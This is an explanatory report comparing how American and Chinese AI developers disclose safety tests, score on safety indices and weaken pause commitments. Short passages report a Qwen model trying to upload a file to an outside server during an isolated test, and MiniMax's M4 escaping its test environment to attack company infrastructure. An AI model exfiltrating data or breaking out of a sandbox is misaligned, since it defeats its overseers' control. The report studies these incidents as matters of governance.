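# AI safety culture in American and Chinese developers, and how national framing shapes the debate on AI risk

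## What does "AI safety" mean in each country, and what is being compared?

AI safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation building artificial intelligence treats danger when safety competes with speed or profit. It matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. American and Chinese companies build almost all of these models, but the two groups publish different things about safety, make different promises and answer to different authorities. People in both countries also cite the rivalry between them when arguing about how much caution AI deserves. A comparison has to start with vocabulary, because the Chinese word usually translated as "safety" has a broader meaning than the English one.

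### The developers

The main American developers, with their models in parentheses, are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok), which now belongs to SpaceX. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most comparisons count it as American because Google's American parent company owns it. Chinese developers include the startups DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (GLM), which older sources call Zhipu. The much larger technology companies Alibaba (Qwen), Tencent and ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, also build large models, as do Baidu and Huawei.

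The strongest American models are more capable than the strongest Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability into an index. The table gives its scores from late October 2026, plus one December score from Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*.

| Model | Developer | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
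| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | closed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 50 | closed |
| MiniMax M4 (December) | MiniMax | 47 | release planned |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | not yet released in October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | open |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 | open |

A coding test within the index gives some idea of where newer Chinese models stand. Graders judge whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept a model's code change. According to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026), MiniMax M4 scored 33% on this test, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 28% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 46% in October.

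The last column of the table concerns a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps the weights closed runs the model on computers it controls and sells access. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download, run and alter the model. Releasing weights affects safety because a developer cannot recall them once people have copied them, and a user with the right skills can train the safeguards away.

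Chinese developers have specialised in open weights for several years, partly for commercial reasons. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt et al., 2025) describes how many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and then overtook it with models of their own. But developers in both countries release both open and closed models. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed when it launched the model in November 2026, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). MiniMax put M4 on sale first and planned to release the weights some weeks later (Mo, 2026, *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？*). The contrast between American and Chinese models is sharper among the highest-ranked ones. The reviewer 有机大橘子 (2026, *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*) counted eleven models above M4 on the index, all of them closed.

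### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and it spread before it had a settled definition. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The IAEA's 2016 definition, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, applies to protection and safety in general and no longer mentions power plants.

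The group puts leadership first. Senior managers state publicly that safety can override production schedules, put safety on board agendas, and avoid paying staff for output alone. Large organisations also have an internal safety unit that is independent of the people it checks and reports to senior management.

The group also wanted staff to report mistakes without fear of blame. Managers should treat an error mainly as something to learn from and encourage people to report flaws in their own work. They may still discipline someone for gross negligence or repeated failures, but never in a way that teaches others to hide their errors. To learn from incidents, managers analyse significant events with the staff involved and later check whether the corrections were made. The group regarded the thoroughness of these reviews as an important indicator of the overall culture.

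The group considered procedures insufficient, because people can follow them mechanically. It also wanted alertness and a questioning attitude, which nobody can inspect directly, so it looked for visible signs of them. It foresaw that every organisation that heard this description would reply that it already worked this way.

Outsiders have less evidence about an AI company's safety culture than a nuclear inspector has about a plant's. They can partly see how much priority leaders give safety. They can read published safety policies and notice when a company delays or restricts a product on safety grounds, which is better evidence because it costs the company money. Bonus criteria and arguments before a launch stay private. Blame-free reporting is the hardest part to see. A company may publish a policy protecting staff who raise concerns, but outsiders usually learn whether its engineers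 trust that policy only when some of them leave and talk.

Outsiders can only partly assess how well a developer learns from incidents. Some developers publish accounts of what went wrong and what they changed, and readers can judge how candid and thorough those accounts are. A company that reports no failures is much harder to judge, because it may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have kept them to itself. A count of published incidents could therefore make the most open company look the most dangerous. Nuclear plants partly avoid this problem by tracking common indicators such as unplanned shutdowns and radiation exposure. AI developers have not agreed on equivalent indicators.

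The nuclear model also fits AI imperfectly in how it assigns responsibility. The IAEA's advisers placed formal responsibility for safety on the organisation that operates the plant, and treated designers as supporting bodies. An AI company that sells access to a closed model is both designer and operator. Once a company releases open weights, whoever downloads them becomes an operator too, and the developer's habits no longer govern how that person uses the model.

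### Anquan, content security and frontier risk

English speakers in the field tend to use "safety" for preventing harm that an AI system causes, whether by accident or through misuse, and "security" for protection against attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so translators have to choose, and their choices vary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which its English version translates as "AI safety and security". In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, pointed out that Western policy writers often translate the same Chinese phrase as just "AI safety".

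The breadth of *anquan* matters beyond translation. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. According to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), he warned of threats to political and ideological security, including political rumours spread with faked video, and of the ability of Claude and GPT models to find and exploit software flaws. An American reader would probably file the first worry under censorship and the second under AI safety, but Chen treated both as questions of *anquan*.

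Content security means keeping a model's output within state rules on politics, social order and lawful speech. Frontier risk, by contrast, is the risk of very large harm from the most capable models, through cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Chinese regulators set out how developers must test content security in a standard that took effect in November 2025. Each developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language its service supports, and update it at least once a month. The questions address 31 risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, though Colville found that some of the other risks match international practice. A body involved in drafting the standard helped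 write a set of sample questions, which lists Taiwan's democratisation as a topic that undermines national unity. A model passes if it declines such a question or gives an acceptable answer. Developers must meet the standard for filing, in which the internet regulator assesses and registers a public AI service before launch.

The content-security test measures what a model is willing to say, while a frontier-risk test for cyberattacks measures what it is able to do. Evaluators can build a simulated company network, give the model ordinary hacking tools, and record how far it gets towards controlling the machines without human help. They commonly switch off the model's safeguards first, because a refusal would not show whether the model could carry out the attack. A model can do well on one of these tests and fail the other badly.

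Observers disagree about what Chinese developers mean when they promise *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has argued that the term in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns, including existential ones. His colleague Scott Singer read the December 2024 pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. Colville thinks this is too hopeful. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the content standard, and he infers from this that they also understand the pledge as putting political security first.

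His evidence is good on what the state demands before launch but weaker on the pledge, because a company can follow a political standard for its filing and still test for weapons risks on its own initiative. Some Chinese companies at least describe work on frontier risk. Stan reported that Alibaba said it had removed training data that would strengthen Qwen4-Max's offensive hacking skills, and had added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Readers therefore can't tell much from the word *anquan* on a document and have to examine each of the tests behind it.

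### Framing

Social scientists use "framing" to mean selecting some aspects of a subject and making them prominent, so that the audience comes away with a particular idea of what the problem is, who or what caused it, and what should happen next. Because frames can differ in what they select without saying anything false, two accurate accounts of the same event can point towards opposite policies.

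For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A writer who sees AI as a contest between nations can report that a Chinese startup is two places from the lead, and naturally conclude that America must speed up. A writer concerned with shared danger can treat the same ranking as a sign that near-frontier capability has spread to a second country, and conclude that the two governments need common rules. ABC News noted that Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, and a writer could frame that fact either way too.

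Both framings appear in print. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, presented cheap, open Chinese models as a possible threat to an American bet on frontier models. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cited experts who attributed a series of Chinese releases to long-term investment and called openness and cooperation vital to "win-win results".

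Some apparent clashes of framing are differences in measurement. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from early October, put the gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Later that month, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, and the best model overall had widened from 3 points to 12. The company had just changed its index, which now relies mostly on tests with private questions or answers. The wider gap therefore partly reflects harder and less familiar tests, and it does not show that Chinese developers lost twelve months of ground.

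### Statements, practices and model behaviour

Researchers who study organisations have long warned against taking a company's account of itself as a description of its culture. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whom nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes at length, advised investigators to compare official values with observed conduct and look for conflicts. In his view, the culture is whatever drives people's conduct where it conflicts with the official values.

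Comparing safety culture at AI developers means separating statements from practices. Statements include safety policies, pledges, launch announcements and system cards, which companies publish with a model to report its tests. Practices are what staff do, such as running tests, postponing launches and investigating incidents. The two can differ, since a company may have sound practices it never writes about or ignore an excellent policy it has published.

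AI adds model behaviour, which has no close counterpart in a power plant's paperwork. Outsiders can often test it without the developer's permission, and it sometimes surprises the developer too. Alibaba's Qwen models show how statements, practice and behaviour differ. Alibaba's announcement that it removed attack-related training data from Qwen4-Max is a statement. Whether its engineers did so, and how thoroughly, is practice, which an outsider cannot check from the announcement. The Canadian AI company Cohere described behaviour in October 2026, when it said that an earlier open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Even if that observation holds up, it concerns one model in one set-up and does not show whether anyone at Alibaba intended the upload, missed it in testing, or knew of it and released the model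 anyway.

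## What do American and Chinese developers publish about the safety of their models?

Published documents are the easiest part of a developer's safety work to compare, because anyone can read them. The big American developers usually publish a system card when they launch a flagship model. Chinese developers more often publish a technical report, which mainly explains how they built the model and how well it performs. Both are the company's own account of its work. If a document reports little testing, the company may have done little, or it may have tested more and not published the results.

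### A system card and a technical report

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) summarises what nine developers had disclosed about tests of their flagship models, allowing a direct comparison. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. The models compared included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Z.ai's GLM-5.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 has about eleven pages on chemical and biological weapons. The company tested whether the model could help someone make either a known weapon or a new one. Nine experts in biology and two in chemistry tried to get dangerous help from the model, then scored how useful the help was and how feasible the resulting plans were. Other tests covered troubleshooting virology experiments, evading DNA suppliers' screening of orders, and predicting what a genetic sequence does. Anthropic ran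 these tests on several versions of the model, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests.

The experts found that the model was good at pulling together published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach. It was also overconfident about whether the steps of a synthesis would work. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach its threshold for new weapons. For known weapons, the company said it was hard to be confident either way and called for protections at least as strong as those it already had for dangerous models. These details let readers dispute specific points, such as whether eleven experts were enough or whether the conclusion is too relaxed.

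Anthropic also published results from hacking tests of Opus 4.7. The model solved 96% of the challenges in one standard set at the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models score close to the maximum on tests of this type. Anthropic had the model try five times to exploit each of 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic also disclosed that, during training, it had experimented with ways to weaken the model's hacking skills.

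On chemical and biological testing of GLM-5, the institute's staff recorded only that Z.ai had released the same version of the model that went through its final safety evaluations. They found no details of which dangers those evaluations covered, how Z.ai tested for them or what it found. For DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, the staff found no mention of chemical or biological testing.

All five American developers in the comparison published some detail about such tests, though the amount varied greatly. Meta devoted nineteen pages to the subject and reported that its model Muse Spark reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards and fell to "moderate or lower" with them. Google described changes it had made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final evaluations. xAI covered biology and chemistry in about two pages and did not say which of its own risk levels Grok 4.1 had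 reached.

Even a long system card is a company's report on itself. The institute's reviewers found that almost no developer had a genuinely independent party check its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers, which limits those testers' independence. OpenAI also told the institute that its own staff had used the model widely for a period before external testing finished.

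American system cards are no longer purely voluntary. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they launch a new frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved.

### How many Chinese releases come with a safety result?

Three Chinese flagship models are a small sample. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

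The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). The result was available at or before launch for only nine releases (1.1%). They found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety, perhaps a general description of safety training or a score for a whole family of models, but no test result that the researchers could tie to the specific model.

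In 22 of the 31 cases, the developer published the result after releasing the model. A developer can still respond to a late result by adding safeguards to a closed model or withdrawing access to it, but cannot do this for copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The figure of 3.6% probably exaggerates how rarely Chinese developers report on their important models. The average of 95 releases per company must include many small or specialised variants, because no company builds 95 flagships in under six years. If releases are counted individually, a developer that releases one model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough safety report only on the largest would score 10%, while a rival that released only the largest, with the same report, would score 100%. The period also begins before ChatGPT made chatbots a mass product, so a single percentage cannot show whether disclosure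 has improved since.

The count is also generous because a release qualifies with any safety result, so one score on a refusal test counts as much as a full set of weapons and hacking evaluations.

SemiAnalysis did not include American companies, so there is no American percentage to compare with the Chinese one. An American count by the same method would also have to include small and specialised models, and would surely be well below 100%. The comparison of flagships avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how many minor variants a company releases. In that comparison, all five American developers and none of the three Chinese ones published details of chemical and biological tests, though the sample is tiny.

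### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute collected its summaries for experts to grade. The Summer 2026 Index, its fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, policies, news reports and outside test results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral did not.

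Seven reviewers then graded the companies, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Each reviewer graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It used the American university scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

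| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

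The three domains not shown are safety frameworks, governance and accountability, and existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The numerical scores are more reliable than the overall letter grades, because the institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. The C is consistent with how the institute graded the other companies, since it rounded their scores down to the nearest grade and OpenAI scored below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

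The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one full grade. The American scores span 2.01 points, almost twice that gap, from xAI at the bottom to Anthropic at the top. xAI also scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Most of the American lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. Meta and xAI average 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese average.

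The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), published half a year earlier in December 2025, had found a similar divide. It described a substantial gap between the top three companies and a next tier that included the American companies Meta and xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Whether a developer is one of those three is therefore a better guide to how much it discloses than whether it is American.

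Small differences in the scores mean little, particularly Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba, since Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba did not. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the seven disagreed. The choice of domains also reflects the institute's own view of AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Existential safety makes up a sixth of every company's score, and someone who thinks that danger is remote would give it less weight. The ranking would probably not change, since no company earned more than a D+ in that domain, and Meta, xAI, Mistral and all three Chinese developers failed it.

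The more serious limitation is that the institute relies on what companies choose to disclose. It acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. A developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing would get a bad grade. The institute also cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful, so a developer that embellished its system card might get a good grade.

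### Misuse reports and training data

System cards describe a model at launch. Some developers also report what people do with their models afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), one of the evidence sheets for the December 2025 Index, lists two such reports that Anthropic published that year. They describe real attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes and how the company detected and responded to them. OpenAI regularly publishes similar accounts.

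The American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies. It found that 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers.

The publisher has a clear interest in the result. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (December 2025), which presented the findings, appeared on a site that the think tank set up to argue that the "open world", led by the United States, must win the AI race. That is a reason to look closely at what the reviewers counted. Yet a single detailed public report from one of the Chinese companies would refute the figure of zero.

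Developers can report misuse to the authorities as well as to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (July 2025), Chinese rules require a provider that detects illegal content or misuse of its model to stop it promptly, fix the problem and inform the authorities. A Chinese company could follow these rules fully and still count as silent in the American Security Project's review. By contrast, the institute's staff found public misuse reports from Anthropic in late 2025, but no framework for reporting serious incidents.

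A regulator that receives a confidential notice can order one company to make changes. A public report also lets other developers look for the same attackers on their own systems and researchers judge whether the company's response was adequate. The drawback for the company is that every case it describes is an admission that someone misused its product.

DeepSeek has also disclosed quite a lot about its training data. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has compared developers' openness since 2023 in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. The center's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on a supplement to a DeepSeek article in the journal *Nature* and on a disclosure page on the company's website. DeepSeek wrote there that it had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body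 of text. It added that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by those models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly.

The assessors judged that this clarified how DeepSeek had acquired the data for its V3 model. They also noted that it did not distinguish between material DeepSeek had gathered from the web and existing datasets, for example for e-books. Even so, DeepSeek volunteered a sensitive fact about its model's origins. Training data is not among the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators, so this openness would not have directly raised DeepSeek's score.

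### Tests that stay private or anonymous

SemiAnalysis's count shows that Chinese companies rarely publish test results, and China Economic Review adds that they could have tested their models in private. There is evidence that some models were tested but few of the results were made public. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, evaluates Chinese models and publishes some of its findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a collaboration with CAICT as part of Z.ai's external safety testing.

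CAICT reported on 15 models in July 2025, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Nine were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, four were versions of Zhipu's GLM and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. ChinAI found that CAICT had identified high risks in its tests of Chinese models, but that most of the reported results were anonymised.

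When a tester publishes anonymous results, the public learns that a problem exists but not whose model has it. A business can't use the results to choose between Qwen and GLM, and a journalist can't ask the developer of the worst model what it plans to do. Anonymity may help the tester, though. CAICT relies on an industry alliance to bring companies into its 2026 evaluations, and a company is probably more willing to take part if a bad result won't appear next to its name. The nuclear industry uses blame-free reporting for a similar reason, but its managers can check whether problems are corrected, which outsiders can't do with an anonymous result.

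CAICT has also narrowed what it publishes. Its safety benchmark had included topics called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which are close to what English speakers mean by loss of control. But according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, its May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. All 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. It is unclear whether CAICT stopped testing the other topics or withheld the results.

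Chinese disclosure has changed since the Index's evidence closed in June 2026. In December, MiniMax described alarming abilities of its new model M4, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*. The company said M4 had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks and found many previously unknown, serious flaws in widely used open-source code. M4 had also combined several weaknesses to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its internal defences. MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions.

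This account is much closer to an American system card than anything the institute's staff had found for the three Chinese flagships. It names dangerous abilities, describes an incident inside the company and explains what changed as a result. It also advertises the product, because a model that can break new cryptography sounds impressive to customers and investors, and the same could be said of American cards. DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk at about the same time, so the Index's statement that the company had no safety framework is out of date, and the score that went with it may be too.

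### Do these comparisons reward Western habits?

A Chinese developer could fairly object that American and European organisations designed most of these measures around what American companies already do. Several of the Index's indicators support this objection. One is whether a company has submitted a report to a process run by the G7, a group of governments that does not include China. Another concerns the European Union's code of practice, and a third is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The Index has no indicator for releasing open weights, which lets outside researchers examine a model in ways that a closed model does not. It does have an indicator for preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which is harder for developers that release open weights.

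The institute concedes that a fair comparison between American and Chinese companies is "challenging", because American companies tend to make voluntary commitments while Chinese companies respond to laws, standards and even drafts of future rules. It suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. It also says that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The Index is therefore weakest as evidence about safety culture, which many readers will want to infer from it.

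To correct for the difference, the institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. If anything, this seems to have helped the Chinese companies. The institute says the companies' ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership".

The gap between the American and Chinese scores hardly changes when the information-sharing domain is left out. The American average falls to about 1.7 and the Chinese average to about 0.7. This is a rough test of the objection, but it suggests that the gap doesn't come mainly from the indicators on publication and voluntary pledges.

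American and Chinese developers earn similar grades in the current-harms domain, which relies much less on what companies write about themselves because it includes outside benchmark results and documented incidents. Converted to numbers, the letter grades average about 1.5 for the American companies and about 1.4 for the Chinese ones, though both figures could be a few tenths too low because the letters are rounded down. Z.ai and Alibaba earned a C-, well above Meta and xAI. The domain also covers privacy, watermarks and military use, and xAI failed it partly because people had used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. The grades therefore can't establish how safely the models themselves behave, but they suggest that the national gap is largest where reviewers depend on a company's own documents.

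That dependence matters most in risk assessment. All three Chinese companies failed this domain, and the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. Chinese developers may report their tests to regulators instead of publishing them. This explanation is plausible for content security, since filing requires an assessment. It is much weaker for frontier risk, because the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed such risks or defined how to assess them. A Chinese company may still have chosen to test for weapons or hacking risks, as MiniMax evidently did with M4, but as of June 2026 no national rule required it to report the results to a regulator.

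The objection also fails to explain differences within each country. xAI operates under the same American norms as Anthropic but scored two points lower, and Mistral, a European company, came last. Some measures of openness show no national pattern. Anthropic publishes both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave, OpenAI publishes only the description, and xAI has released some of its instructions. Google DeepMind and Meta publish neither, and nor do the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

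Publishing safety test results is also useful whichever country's developers do it. A hospital or software company that downloads an open Chinese model needs to know what the model can do. If the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and told only its regulator, or nobody, the hospital or company has to repeat the tests or use the model without the results.

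## What have developers promised to do if a model becomes dangerous?

Safety tests make a difference only if the developer acts on the results. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated level of danger. The timing matters because the company commits itself before it has a finished model, a launch date and customers waiting.

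In 2023 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a policy setting out what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company. Since then DeepSeek has published a detailed policy, while the big American developers have loosened some of the strongest promises in theirs.

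### How a safety framework works

OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. A model came close to the framework's highest level in 2026.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will track three dangers that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

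It then sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. In cybersecurity, High means roughly that a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

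Staff test for these abilities while they develop the model, mainly with automated tests. They follow up with closer investigation, for instance by outside experts.

The results determine which safeguards the company needs. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and protecting the weights from theft. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, as 杨 explains in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. This is because a model that can break into well-defended networks is a danger to the company and others on the internet even before release.

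Finally, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, though a committee of the board can reverse the decision, and outsiders have no vote at any stage.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

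A company with a vaguely worded threshold can release almost any model without breaking its promise, because the company also decides what the words mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published frameworks on their risk management, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most developers also scored close to zero on looking for dangers not already on their lists. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do.

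### The weakened promises to pause

The most demanding promise in a framework is to stop if safeguards are not ready. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made some version of this promise and have since weakened it.

Anthropic's change was the largest. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. It now promises to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on risk and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts.

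Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

OpenAI promised in December 2023 that it would not develop a model further if the risk remained critical after safeguards. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework still requires staff to halt development at the Critical level until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. But it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.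 The company also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind wrote in its May 2024 framework that if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take further precautions. In February 2025, it added that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that such measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations take them.

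In early 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level if the company could not reduce the risk, but it later softened this promise too. Even the original promise depended partly on competitors, because Meta counted a model as critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and a model is no longer unique once a rival has released one with the same ability.

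Critics reply that these clauses remove the promise when companies face competition, which is the situation it was meant for, since a company without competitors has little need of a pledge to be careful. If each company may relax its rules when another does, one careless developer can loosen the rules for all of them. Chris Painter of METR was particularly worried about Anthropic's move away from clear thresholds because he feared that danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

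The companies have a good case for making a pause in training depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic stopped for a year and nobody else did, the world would still have about as many dangerous models, and a less cautious company might have built the best of them. The case is weaker for safeguards. A company's unprotected model can still do harm when a rival's is unprotected too, especially if the two help different attackers or have different weaknesses. OpenAI's conditions partly account for this. Anthropic's condition is hard for outsiders to check, since the company decides whether it is ahead. On Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, Claude led GPT by one point.

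Revisions do not always weaken a framework, since developers have learned a lot about testing since 2023 and some early thresholds were probably in the wrong place. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a weaker commitment without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Frameworks also contain much besides the promise to pause. After Anthropic dropped its promise, the Future of Life Institute still ranked the company first in its Summer 2026 Index, partly because its safety framework was comparatively well established.

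### Chinese pledges from Seoul to Shanghai

The main international promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the original sixteen signatories. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

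Z.ai missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (November 2025) found no public framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. All five American developers in the comparison had one, but xAI, which had also accepted the Seoul deadline, published its framework half a year late, in August 2025.

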